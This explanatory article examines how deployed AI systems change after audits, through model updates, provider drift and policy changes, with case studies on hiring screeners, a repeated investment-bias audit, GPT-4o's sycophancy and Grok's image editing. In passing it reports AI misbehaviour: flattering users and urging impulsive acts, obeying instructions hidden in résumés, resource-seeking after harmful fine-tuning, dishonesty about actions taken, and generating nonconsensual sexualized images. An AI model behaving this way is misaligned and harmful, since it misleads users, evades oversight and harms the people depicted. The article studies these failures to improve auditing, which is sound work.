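# How the effects of AI rules change after deployment, and whether one-off audits suffice

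## What an audit of a deployed AI system certifies

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that runs it, against a stated standard. Regulators order audits to test compliance with a law, companies commission them to find faults, and outside researchers conduct them to document harm. *AI auditing* (2024) defines the term more strictly. The assessor must be independent of the team that built the system, the target must be specific and identifiable, and the assessment must apply stated expectations in order to hold somebody accountable. Such an audit yields a finding about one object on the date of the examination, but regulators and customers rely on that finding for months or years. In that time the AI model, the company's instructions to it and users' habits may all change, so a rule can work on the day of the audit and fail later even if the company has broken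 no promise.

### From a rule to an outcome

A company might screen job applications with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its software sends the model a job description, the screening rules and the text of a résumé. The model returns a score or a recommendation, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) divides such a screener into document intake, controls on who may change the rules, the model with its prompts, a record of each assessment, and human review.

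Several steps separate a rule about this tool from its effect. A government adopts the rule, as New York City did with Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The company then adds a safeguard, perhaps by removing names from résumés or by letting only a senior administrator waive a job requirement. The safeguard changes the tool's output, and recruiters follow, adjust or ignore that output when deciding whom to interview. The *governance outcome* is the behaviour or harm that the rule is meant to change, as measured in use. Here it would be the difference between groups in their chance of an interview.

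The impact ratio, a common measure in hiring, divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination. Suppose the screener shortlists 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, so the tool passes. Recruiters then interview 40 of the shortlisted men and 30 of the shortlisted women. As a share of all applicants, the interview rates give a ratio of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which fails even though the screener shortlisted men and women at similar rates.

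Many audits stop before this last step. Roy and colleagues did not study recruiters' behaviour or hiring outcomes, so their results describe only the screening tool. They also cite experimental evidence that biased LLM recommendations alter the decisions of the people who review them, so recruiters may not correct the tool's errors.

The choice of measure matters as much as the point of measurement. A screener that picked applicants at random would have nearly equal selection rates across groups but would be useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore treats competence as something to audit alongside bias, and describes an audit of two commercial personality-prediction tools whose results changed with the file format of the résumé. Two reasonable measures can also give opposite verdicts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites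 the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant in a US court will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it rated as risky who did not reoffend. The developer, relying on the same underlying data, replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group.

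### The outcome as a function of time

Once somebody has fixed the measure, the outcome at time *t* can be written as

Y(t) = f(model(t), policy(t), users(t), environment(t))

The *model* is whatever the provider serves when the company's software sends a request. The *policy* covers the company's screening rules, prompts, permissions and filters. The *users* are the recruiters and the applicants, who may learn to tailor their applications to the system. The *environment* is everything else that affects the result, such as the mix of applicants and the state of the job market.

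Results from Roy and colleagues suggest how strongly the first two inputs matter. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, removing or adding known qualifications, and had four LLMs assess each one 20 times. When the models worked through a checklist of qualifications, they noticed that a required one was missing between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. The score that best separated a model's "shortlist" decisions from its "reject" decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. A company that switched models but kept a pass mark of 60 could therefore select quite different candidates.

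Policy also had a large effect. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how the software presented permissions and marked off outside text. Better arrangements cut the models' compliance with unauthorised insiders' requests to override the rules from about 65% to 1%, and with instructions that candidates had hidden in their résumés from about 96% to below 6%. The experiments compared set-ups rather than dates, so they show that the outcome is sensitive to the model and the policy but do not measure how often either changes in practice.

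The evidence here on the other two inputs is thinner. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that after release, data shift, users adjust to a system's outputs, and people find uses nobody planned for. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that an audit's threshold for flagging bias, which its developers had tuned on one set of data, worked poorly on another. A change in the applicant pool could therefore make both the threshold and the audit's result unreliable.

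An auditor who examines the tool at time t₀ measures Y(t₀), with some sampling error. Anyone who relies on the result at a later time t₁ assumes that Y(t₁) is close to Y(t₀). This assumption is safe if none of the four inputs has changed. It may also hold if they have changed, because some changes do not affect the outcome and others cancel out. But the auditor learns only the level of Y from a single measurement, and almost nothing about how Y responds to each input, so the auditor cannot tell which changes would be harmless.

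A laboratory test replaces real users and real applicants with stand-ins. Roy and colleagues used LLM-generated résumés that 15 experts had checked, and no recruiters took part. Such a test measures f(model, policy, test users, test environment), which can differ from Y(t₀) even on the day of the audit.

The inputs also influence one another. If the model's scores affect recruiters' choices and the company then retrains the model on those choices, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which the system learns from data on behaviour it has already changed.

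Companies that rent a model face a particular difficulty because the provider controls it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result for such a model a dated claim, since the rule covers a class of systems but the evidence covers one model on one date. The provider may later serve the same model differently (*version drift*), or may replace the model sold under a name, retire it, or redirect the name to another model (*product drift*). The *temporal validity* of an audit result is the period during which it still describes the system in use.

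### Four kinds of check

Methods of checking a deployed system differ mainly in what triggers the check. The trigger determines the *detection delay*, the time between a change in the system and the check that reveals it.

| Check | Definition | For the hiring tool | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off audit | A structured check against a standard, done once | A bias test before launch | No limit: later changes go unseen |
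| Periodic audit | An audit repeated at fixed intervals | The same test every January | Up to the full interval, plus the time the audit takes |
| Event-triggered audit | An audit that a stated event sets off | A retest whenever the model version changes | Short if somebody notices the event, otherwise no limit |
| Continuous monitoring | Ongoing measurement in use, with a set response when a measure crosses a limit | Weekly impact ratios, with a pause in screening below 0.8 | The time needed to collect enough decisions |

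If audits are annual and a change is equally likely on any day of the year, the next audit begins six months after the change on average. An event-triggered audit can avoid this delay, but only if the event was listed in advance and someone notices it. A company knows when it has rewritten its own prompts, but it may not know that its provider has adjusted the model. A gradual change in how recruiters use the scores produces no event at all. Continuous monitoring can catch gradual change if it affects a quantity the company tracks.

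Monitoring differs from record-keeping because it includes a set response to the results. A dashboard that shows a ratio of 0.7 does not protect applicants if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

### Outputs, processes and the people who examine them

An auditor can examine what a system returns or how a company runs it. To audit outputs, the auditor submits inputs and checks the replies for errors or bias. Roy and colleagues, for example, put different Indian surnames on the same résumés and compared the scores. They found no statistically significant link between scores and surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. But individual cases still diverged sharply in ways that a summary figure would not show. One model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another.

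An audit of processes examines who in the organisation may change the screening rules, who approves exceptions, what is logged, and what happens after a complaint. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that auditors of governance rely more on case studies and on journalistic or even ethnographic methods to work out who knew what, and when.

Evidence from outputs and evidence from processes probably go out of date at different rates. If the company replaces its model in March, the selection rates from January describe a model it no longer uses. A January finding that the company retests every new model before release may well still hold, but it includes no figure for the new model, and a company can follow its procedure faithfully and still release a biased screener. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2024) treats the available approaches as complementary and calls for combining them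 into procedures that cover how people design and use AI systems and what effects the systems have over time.

The kind of audit someone can do depends on their access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a company's internal teams have "white-box" access, including to the model's workings and training data. Third-party auditors whom the company trusts get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Academic researchers, civil-society groups and users generally have "black-box" access, meaning they can submit inputs and read outputs. Outsiders can therefore test a hiring tool that is open to them, but they will seldom learn how the company handles exceptions unless the company agrees to tell them or a law requires it to.

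The people with the most access to a system are usually the least independent. *AI auditing* accepts an in-house team as auditors if it is adequately separate from the engineers. Diakopoulos emphasizes the internal unit's power and independence, and suggests that a product team checking its own work is doing "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

### Continuous auditing, from accounting to AI

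Accountants faced the problem of audits going out of date decades earlier, when companies moved their books onto computers. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, first published in 1991) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for the company's internal auditors. It compared key figures from large paperless systems with set standards and alerted the auditor to problems.

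*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996), a later account by one of the software's designers, describes how it worked. The software copied routine management reports to a separate workstation, extracted figures such as the number of bills issued, and tested relationships that ought to hold between them. For instance, the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. A large enough discrepancy raised an alarm. Minor alarms concerned the auditing software itself, and the most serious went to top management. The software ran tests every day that auditors would normally run once a year, and an auditor stepped in only for exceptions.

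From the start, Vasarhelyi expected continuous auditing to need more initial work than a traditional audit, and thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds well. Adoption was slow. Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi (2018), in *Continuous Auditing*, describe it as "nominal", although several large companies were trying the method on single business processes. By then, it was used mainly by internal audit departments. The editors expected it to improve audit quality but acknowledged that nobody had studied this empirically.

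In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) describe traditional audits as snapshots and note that an adaptive system that complies at one time may not comply later. They propose auditing AI systems automatically, in near real time, against relevant norms and standards. They also scored published tools and frameworks on six criteria, such as automation and regular repetition. They rated seven as highly suitable for continuous auditing, ten as moderately suitable and eighteen as of low or uncertain suitability.

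The accounting methods do not transfer directly to AI systems. Minkkinen and colleagues observe that those methods follow business processes such as purchase orders and invoices. The amounts in a billing system must add up, so a mismatch points to an error. No such rule determines how many women a fair screener should shortlist from a given pool. The researchers also worry that an automated auditor may become as opaque as the system it examines and then need an auditor of its own. They recommend keeping automated auditors simple and transparent. Because the method requires constant access, they think it suits internal auditors best, at least for now, but internal audits are less independent than outside ones.

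### Depth and timeliness

There is a good case for a thorough audit. An outside team can spend weeks on one system, reading documents, interviewing staff and building tests for rare but serious situations, then sign a verdict that a regulator can act on. Monitoring usually covers only a handful of quantities, and the company that collects them has an interest in making them look good. But monitoring is faster, and a weekly measure may reveal within a month a fault that would otherwise have lasted until the next annual audit.

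Audits can be combined with automated monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies building the most advanced models, recommends checking each claim about a system as often as the thing it describes tends to change. It reserves automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest, including configuration and patterns of user behaviour, and would let an assurance lapse when its assumptions fail. But *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing as open questions.

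A company that runs an unchanging model on its own servers, for a steady stream of similar vacancies, can reasonably rely on one audit for longer than a company that rents a model and rewrites its prompts every month. Even the first company would still have to watch for changes in its recruiters and applicants.

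## How model updates change audited behaviour

A company that rents a language model sends requests to it and receives replies through an application programming interface (API). The company's software specifies a model by name in each request, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. The provider can therefore change how the company's tool behaves after an audit, even if the company leaves its own prompts, screening rules and software unchanged.

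### Where a provider can change the system

A request passes through several stages, and a change at any of them can alter what the customer gets back. The provider's software looks up the model's name and routes the request to a group of servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The servers use the weights and the text of the request to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A sampling routine picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Default settings determine how random the picks are and how long the model reasons before it answers. Filters may block the request or the reply.

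Retraining a model changes its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start from a base model, train it on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model produces responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts affects the result. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024.

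Retraining for a narrow purpose can have broad effects. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests unrelated to medicine and to choose options that expanded their own resources. Because the shift was concentrated in a few areas, an overall score across all the test questions would have missed it. Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often commercial updates cause it.

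One of the two models in the same experiment can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. If a provider shortened the default reasoning to save money, it could expose behaviour that an audit at the old setting could not have detected.

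A developer can change a model's safety filter without changing the model itself. Facchini records that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

Changes to infrastructure can alter behaviour too, sometimes by accident. In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

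Users complained from early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The damage depended on how customers accessed the model. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so an auditor who tested the model there would probably have found no problem.

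A provider can change which model a name refers to. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A provider can also retire a model, which forces customers to choose a successor.

Version drift includes new filters, defaults and infrastructure. Product drift includes replacement, redirection and retirement, as well as retraining under an old name, since new weights make a new model. A customer who sees only an unchanged name cannot tell which kind of drift has occurred.

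### The same audit a year later

Facchini repeated an audit to find out how much its result changes in practice. The audit was set in a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen startups. Each prompt asked the model to act as an investor, read the same short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and return a decision and, if it chose to invest, an amount in euros. Only the founder varied. Facchini combined two genders, six origin groups with three names per gender, and six universities to create 216 founder profiles. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries. Every model assessed every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

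The first wave, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, in September 2026, covered six. The third, five weeks later, tested six models on the original pitch and five new pitches. The three waves spanned 13 months and took 248,400 calls.

Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, was still available under the same name for the second wave. Its name includes a release date, which is supposed to tie it to a fixed version. Both waves used byte-for-byte identical prompts.

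Facchini's main measure was the elite-education premium, the extra money that the models awarded to founders from elite universities. Facchini expressed it as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values:

d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for other founders) / pooled standard deviation

In September 2025, gpt-4.1 awarded elite founders €16,950 more than other founders on average. A year later the gap was €12,966. The effect size *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts (roughly €36,000 in the first wave), fell from 0.47 to 0.37. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would have received more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time in the first wave and 60% in the second.

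Other effects changed more. Founders with French names had received more than those with White American names (*d* = 0.30), but this advantage disappeared. The penalties for having studied in China or Britain rather than the United States shrank by 60% and 79%, respectively. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences at least this large would occur about once in 200 tries.

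The evidence for any one of the nine changes is weaker. Thousands of calls make small differences look certain, but they used only 36 founder names, and an effect that depends on a few of those names may not hold for others. When Facchini treated the names as the unit of analysis and corrected for testing nine effects at once, no single change remained statistically significant. The fall in the elite premium was significant when each call was counted separately (p = 0.029), but not under the stricter test (p = 0.585). A further check ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in the premium, so the 2025 figure was still roughly right.

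Run-to-run variation in gpt-4.1 probably does not explain the change in the elite premium. In the third wave, after five weeks, the premium was 0.38. It changed ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks. The effects of being female, Latinx or Kurdish changed by similar amounts over the two intervals, so ordinary variation could explain those changes.

The study has two other weaknesses. In the first wave, Facchini did not log which model OpenAI reported as having answered, and OpenAI's usage records no longer reach back that far. Facchini therefore relies on the code that sent the requests as evidence that they went to gpt-4.1. Even if they did, Facchini cannot tell from the replies whether OpenAI served the same weights differently or quietly replaced them, so version drift is an interpretation here. Facchini also developed the theory, and the hypotheses about change over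 time, after seeing the data from the first two waves, and so describes those results as a check of whether the data fit the theory.

### What happened when successors took over

Providers had withdrawn the other three models. Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral retired mistral-large-2411, and the hosting company Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Facchini instead tested the models a customer would probably have moved to, and also compared gpt-4.1 with a newer OpenAI model on the same day. The amounts below count a rejected founder as receiving zero.

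| Provider | Original and successor | Average extra amount for elite founders | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.6-sol | €12,966 to €24,987 | 0.37 to 0.34 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash to gemini-3.7-flash | €32,141 to €21,051 | 0.42 to 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 to V4-Pro | €31,421 to €75,055 | 0.24 to 0.77 |
| Mistral | large-2411 to large-2512 | €24,084 to €19,691 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

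The overall pattern of effects differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. The direction of Mistral's change depended on the measure. Its gap in euros fell slightly, but the standardised gap (*d*) more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less.

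DeepSeek's bias shifted from how much funded elite founders received towards whether elite founders were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them €30,435 more on average. With the new model, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts among funded founders was €9,403. If a rule had required the fund to report the gap in amounts among funded founders, its reports would have shown a large improvement, even though the gap in funding rates had grown almost fivefold.

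Only the OpenAI comparison isolates the effect of switching models. For the other three providers, Facchini measured the original model in 2025 and its successor in 2026, so other changes during that year could have contributed to the difference. A customer forced to switch would have experienced the effects of the switch and those other changes together, so the practical conclusion is much the same.

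Some newer models also changed over the five weeks between the second and third waves. The premium from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while the model name in the replies stayed the same. The premium from gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run in September. Facchini attributes the gpt-5.6-sol change to an unstable model but draws no conclusion about the cause of the Claude change, because one repetition per model gives no estimate of normal variation. An auditor who runs a test only once could likewise mistake an unusual day's results for the model's normal behaviour.

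### What the old audit was still good for

The direction of the main bias persisted. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers and all three waves. On the six pitches of the third wave, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini argues that the bias belongs to a whole class of models because they learn from similar records of past investment. A fund that learned in 2025 that its screening tool favoured elite graduates would have been right to keep that warning in mind after every switch, but it could not have relied on the effect staying the same size or continuing to appear in the amounts.

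This persistence may not extend to other findings. Facchini chose the elite premium as a test case partly because it was large and common to all the models. The advantage for French names was smaller and not common to all the models, and it seems to have vanished from gpt-4.1 within a year. A finding of no bias would probably be even less durable, since it gives no reason to expect the next model to be unbiased too. One remedy Facchini proposes is to audit a provider's successive models as a class, which would show which findings tend to carry over.

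### How much warning customers get

Customers could plan new audits around model changes if they knew when the changes were coming. Facchini examined the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, and coded 43 passages on how these companies change and retire models.

| Company | Notice promised for generally available models | Notice given for the audited model |
|---|---|---|
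| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not applicable: Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised in the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Every period in the table is much shorter than the year for which New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool.

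The promises are also legally weak, because they appear in documentation that the company can edit. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private agreements, which Facchini did not see. The coding also relies on one person's judgement, with help from a language model, although it covered only what the documents state explicitly.

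Notice periods apply to retirement, which is a form of product drift, but companies usually give no date for version drift. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but it doesn't record when. Four of the six companies offer model names that should always return the same version. Only Anthropic makes that promise without restriction, though the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. A fixed name therefore protects a customer against some changes in the weights, but not against changes in the other stages of a request.

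### Changed behaviour or lost ability

A commercial model's behaviour can change substantially between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

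*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the paper, disputes the conclusion many readers drew, that GPT-4 had become less capable. It argues that the results showed changed behaviour but gave no evidence of lost ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, and cheaper later training affects when it uses them. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", which suggests that neither could do the task.

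The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the paper, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. The March model looks more competent in these results than in the critics' test, probably because the composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of all composites in their range are even, while the critics removed every number with a factor below 30. In both tests, the June model answered "composite" almost regardless of the number.

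Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The March version complied, in replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version mostly gave just an answer, in about four characters. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the gap shrank, with the March version scoring 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. A change in the form of the replies also explains the programming result. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed these, 70% of the programs passed their tests, up from 52% in March. The objection is therefore clearly right about programming, since the newer model's code was better.

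The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to an auditor than it did in the public argument. Rules on deployed systems usually concern what a system does, so a program that fails because of stray formatting still counts as a failure. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes the same point about products built on these models, which can break when the model's behaviour changes even if its ability doesn't.

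Some of the changes affected how the models followed safety rules. Chen and colleagues asked the models 100 questions they were not supposed to answer. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. With a well-known prompt designed to get round the safeguards, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%. An audit using the plain questions would have ranked GPT-3.5 as the stricter model in March and GPT-4 as the stricter in June. The study compared only two dates, so it cannot show whether the models changed gradually or all at once.

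### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI already had a rule against this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

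Before launching the update, OpenAI ran standard tests of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations aimed mainly at malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. The results looked good. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users in the trial. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

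OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed their combined effect.

OpenAI noticed the failure quickly because it was monitoring the model in use. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, staff had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the behaviour. Outside audits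 on 1 April and 1 May would have examined much the same model and missed the episode.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so an audit triggered by an announcement would not have started in time. Afterwards, the company committed to describing even small updates, adding tests for sycophancy, and letting behavioural problems block a launch.

### Later cases

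A model's behaviour can also improve between audits. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and the researchers counted helpful behaviours, such as challenging a false belief, and harmful ones, such as reinforcing it. Tests of gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. Tests of the model served under the same name in early October found roughly the reverse.

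The August figures came from an existing benchmark and the October figures from the researchers' own tests, so a difference in procedure could account for some of the reversal. This is less likely because results for the older GPT-4o model barely changed between the two. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and a language model did the grading. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" when they can change so fast, since their own repeated test revealed the change.

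The same model could also behave differently depending on how people reached it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offers that API model as a way to study the website's behaviour. Most auditors test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so their results may not reflect how the public's version behaves, even before the provider changes anything.

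In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of behaviour tests. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become worse at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. Tests before a release can catch faults that arrive with a new model, but they could not have caught the surge in Anthropic's misrouted requests, which followed a routine adjustment to server traffic and involved no new model.

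## What happens when a company changes its policies or safeguards

A company can change what its AI system does without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it put a new safety filter on Fable 5. It usually announces such a change as a policy, for example that the chatbot will refuse a certain kind of request or that moderators will stop removing a certain kind of post. An auditor can check a policy's wording in an afternoon, but learning whether the policy changed what users see takes much longer.

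### From a policy to an output

Suppose a company decides that its image generator must not make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. The quickest step is to add an instruction to the text that the model receives with every request, as OpenAI did on the night it tried to contain ChatGPT's sycophancy. Models don't always follow instructions, so the company may also install a filter that blocks any request or finished image scoring above a threshold. It can limit the feature to paying customers, or to certain countries or products. It can also enforce the policy afterwards by removing images and suspending accounts.

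All of these methods leave gaps. An access limit reduces how many people can make a request, but the model may still comply for those who keep access. A filter protects only the products whose requests pass through it, so the same model can refuse a request on a website and comply with it in an app. Moderators may act on one report and miss a similar one. A company can also reverse a safeguard later, sometimes just by moving a threshold, and outsiders may not notice. The restrictions on the chatbot Grok in January 2026 had partial coverage and uneven enforcement. Meta deliberately reversed a safeguard a year earlier when it loosened its automated moderation.

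### Grok's image editing

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. People can use Grok in its own app, on its website, or publicly on X, where it replies in the thread. Making and spreading a fake sexual image of someone used to require finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it elsewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that a single public request on X could now do all of this.

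xAI introduced the editing feature in December 2025. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use soared. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for the New York Times.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made on X over 11 days from 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from the period were sexualized. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of people who were probably children,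 which implies about 23,000 such images in total. Sampling error in the 65% is under one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it relies on only 101 cases, and sampling error alone gives it a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of a sexualized image matters more than the sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the estimate covered anyone in underwear or swimwear and that the researchers did not look at the prompts. The 3 million may therefore include pictures of people who do not exist. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualized images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that such images made up at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million. Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually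 explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reports that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of some 20,000 images. All three counts show a very large problem, but the definition could move the share by 20 points or more.

X imposed its first limit on 9 January (8 January according to the Times), requiring most users to have a paid subscription to generate or edit images through Grok on X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the standalone app was still free.

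X announced the second limit on 14 January, saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well as everyone else. Kapoor also quotes a block on generating such pictures of real people on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Grok's restrictions now varied by product and by the user's country. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly ignored requests for the clothing X had named but still made some similar pictures. The app and the website still let users generate sexual content in private.

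X also did not remove all of the existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reports, and images could remain available at their own web addresses after X took down the posts.

### Tests after the limits

Reuters tested the Grok chatbot rather than the public account. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualized or humiliating changes, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%), according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%).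 ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so a much stricter safeguard was feasible.

The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed and every prompt were an independent test, a gap that large would still arise about one time in ten. The prompts were probably not fully independent, since nine people wrote them and some prompts followed up on earlier replies. Reuters had asked the company for comment five days before the late-January test, so the company had time to react, but the company did not say whether it had changed anything. It is also unclear what stopped the other 24 attempts. Only seven got a reply from Grok describing the request as inappropriate. Others got no reply, a generic error, or pictures of different people.

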